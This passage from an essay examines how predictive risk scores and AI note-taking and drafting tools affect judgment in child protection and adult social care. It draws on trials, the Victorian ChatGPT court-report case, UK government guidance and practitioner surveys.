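One discussion was about a boy with a score of 19 and a report of possible neglect. A worker observed that "he gets soap to wash himself, even if it's small pieces", that he didn't sound malnourished and that he had eventually got home from school. The team decided not to investigate. The decision might show good practical judgment, since small pieces of soap are a sign of poverty more than of neglect, but the team might equally have explained each clue away, as people did in the poor decisions that Klein reviewed. Eiermann and colleagues had no data on what happened to the boy or the other children, so the recordings can't show which it was.

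The workers were also sometimes mistaken about the score. Several talked as if it included parents' criminal records, which it didn't, and some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

The order of events may partly explain how a score that changed only two decisions in Douglas County could have reduced injuries elsewhere. In Grimon and Mills's county, a worker looked up the score after the team had heard the report but before it settled on a decision. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after making an assessment, and people tend to defend a view they have just argued for. The recordings also capture only changes that somebody mentioned aloud. If the score made workers look harder at the custody arrangements but nobody said so, Eiermann and colleagues would not have detected the change.

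In a third trial, workers did follow the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score along with the usual case records. Children with the highest scores became more likely to get services or enter foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Some of that fall may be because children in foster care no longer lived with the reported parents.

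A language model could close much of the gap that these workers noticed. Most of what they cited was in the caller's report, which a model could read. It could also learn that reports made during a divorce need care, and a council could give it a list of local services. It would probably still lack a worker's memory of the family from an earlier visit, unless somebody had written that down. The trials therefore show that people can add a good deal to a formula that ignores the latest report, but not that they would add as much to a model that had read it.

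### A doll in a court report

A model can also misread the report it is given. In December 2023, the child protection department in Victoria, Australia, told the state's information commissioner that one of its workers had used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges related to sexual offences. Courts use such reports to help decide whether a child can safely stay at home.

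OVIC's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) describes a case in which a child's father had used a doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report counted the doll in the parents' favour because they had given the child "age appropriate toys", although the father's use of it should have caused alarm.

A person can see what is wrong with that sentence without years of experience. The most likely explanation is that assessments of parents very often list suitable toys as a strength, and the model produced the usual phrase even though one detail had reversed its meaning. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing. The model failed at the part of judgment that involves interpreting facts, since somebody had already noticed the doll and recorded what the father did with it.

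The worker could have corrected the report before it reached the court. But fluent text in the right professional style is easy to skim, and a tired worker may look for spelling mistakes and wrong dates instead of asking whether each sentence makes sense. OVIC held the department responsible for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure the information was accurate and to prevent its disclosure. The worker had passed the family's details to a foreign company outside the department's control by typing them into ChatGPT.

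According to iTnews' *Vic case worker used ChatGPT to draft child protection report*, the commissioner said that the error had not changed the outcome for the child, and ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools. The case involved a model from 2023, and a current one given the same facts would be much less likely to make this mistake. The case shows that such an error can get past the person who is supposed to catch it, but a single case can't show how often such errors occur or how often workers make comparable ones unaided.

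### Note-taking tools in British social work

British councils have mostly chosen to bring AI into social workers' paperwork. Social workers have long complained about how much they have to write, and the National Workload Action Group's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording*, a report for the UK government's Department for Education, says that recording more than necessary takes up their time. The tools now in use record a conversation, transcribe it and draft a summary or an assessment. The staff procedures of Cheshire West and Chester Adult Social Care describe one such tool, Magic Notes.

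The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils, and many said that AI transcription tools saved them time. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that they differed widely about how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking the results. The institute also found that councils' evaluations focused more on efficiency than on what happened to the people receiving care. Social Work Today adds that the researchers were concerned about invented content and biased summaries, such as those in the LSE study that played down women's needs. Councils will have difficulty choosing a product that avoids these problems because, according to Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*, buyers have no detailed information about how the tools compare on accuracy or bias.

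If Dina's phone had recorded her visit to Mrs Hale, even a perfect transcript would leave out the silent radio, the cold tea and the hand on the furniture, unless Dina had mentioned them aloud. It would include the words "I slept badly but I'm fine" and a request not to ring the daughter, so a summary would describe a client who had a poor night and reported no problems. If Dina wrote the note herself, in two spare minutes without help, she would probably put "not herself".

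Good use of the tool might avoid this. A social worker who doesn't have to type can look at the person and the room, then go back to the car and dictate what they saw. Whether they do so depends on how much time they have and whether the draft already looks finished. Workers also think about a visit when they write it up, because they have to decide what mattered. A worker who corrects a draft starts from the model's selection of details. None of the research so far seems to have measured whether this makes their later decisions better or worse.

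### Which tasks services hand over

On 20 November 2026, the UK government published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), its first guidance on AI for the whole of social care in England. The Department for Education wrote it jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. It is aimed mainly at councils and has no statutory force. The health department's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists tasks that AI can help with: transcribing and summarising notes, translating, searching long case histories and spotting gaps in a person's support. The two chief social workers for England welcomed the guidance, and Isabelle Trowler, who covers children's services, praised it for keeping practitioners "and their professional judgement central".

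The department's main evidence is a pilot in Swindon, where social workers used an AI tool in assessments of what care an adult needs:

| Part of the assessment | Before | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with the person | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Writing up | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |

Saving 3.5 hours per assessment is a very large gain for an overstretched service. But an hour of that came out of the conversation, when a social worker gets to know someone. That hour may have been spent typing while the person waited, or it may have included the slow start in which someone like Mrs Hale complains about the bins before mentioning that she has stopped using the stairs. The figures measure only time, so we can't tell from them whether the conversations became more efficient or less thorough.

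Practitioners elsewhere also prefer to use chatbots for paperwork. Goldie, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots in Mental Health*, asked 23 Australian psychologists, counsellors, social workers and others to choose the three most useful of 11 possible uses for a chatbot. Fifteen chose writing case notes. The researchers tested whether participants picked three of the 11 uses more often than chance, and only case notes reliably passed. Some participants liked the idea of thinking through a session with a chatbot, though they didn't feel they needed to.

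The practitioners were more divided about letting clients use a chatbot. After watching an 11-minute demonstration, 12 of the 22 who answered said they were likely to recommend one to a client. One practitioner could imagine it as an emergency point of contact but would not be comfortable with "anything beyond that, especially involving complex risk". Another thought that AI couldn't help people with lasting wounds from childhood. The interviews took place in 2024, and only one of the 23 practitioners had ever used a chatbot for mental health support, so the answers reflect expectations more than experience.

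Official advice is cautious about care plans too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says that evidence that AI can write truly personalised plans is limited, and that care staff must review each one. It is much more positive about sensors, which can detect changes in how someone walks, sounds of disturbance at night, or signs of pain in the face of a person who can't speak. These tools supply some of the observations that text lacks. A sensor in Mrs Hale's hall might have picked up her unsteady walk before Dina arrived, though the office could not have learned from it whether she wanted anyone to know.

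Peterborough's council has gone further and given its staff an assistant, Hey Geraldine, that answers questions by drawing on what an experienced occupational therapist knows. The Department of Health and Social Care says the assistant has answered more than 1,200 questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, or some 300 hours in all. Like the interviews with neonatal nurses, it puts one practitioner's experience into words that others can use. But an expert consulted in person may also ask a question back, such as whether the client can reach the grab rail with a wet hand. The figures don't show how often the assistant's answers were right, or whether it asks such questions.

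In practice, paperwork is hard to separate from judgment. Searching a long case history requires deciding which old events bear on the present one, and spotting gaps in support requires judging what the person needs. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in most of the UK, now attaches an AI summary to the referrals it receives. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, puts the number at about 1,200 cases a month and notes that the service has published no accuracy figure for the summaries. A caseworker still makes the decision and is answerable for it, but now reads the summary first and may overlook a detail that it omits or makes seem harmless.

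Banning the tools wouldn't stop workers from using them without permission, as the one in Victoria apparently did. In Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers said that social workers would come across AI when looking things up online, even if their employer hadn't introduced it. He made the comment when the association issued its own advice, which warned of bias, invented content and a lack of context.
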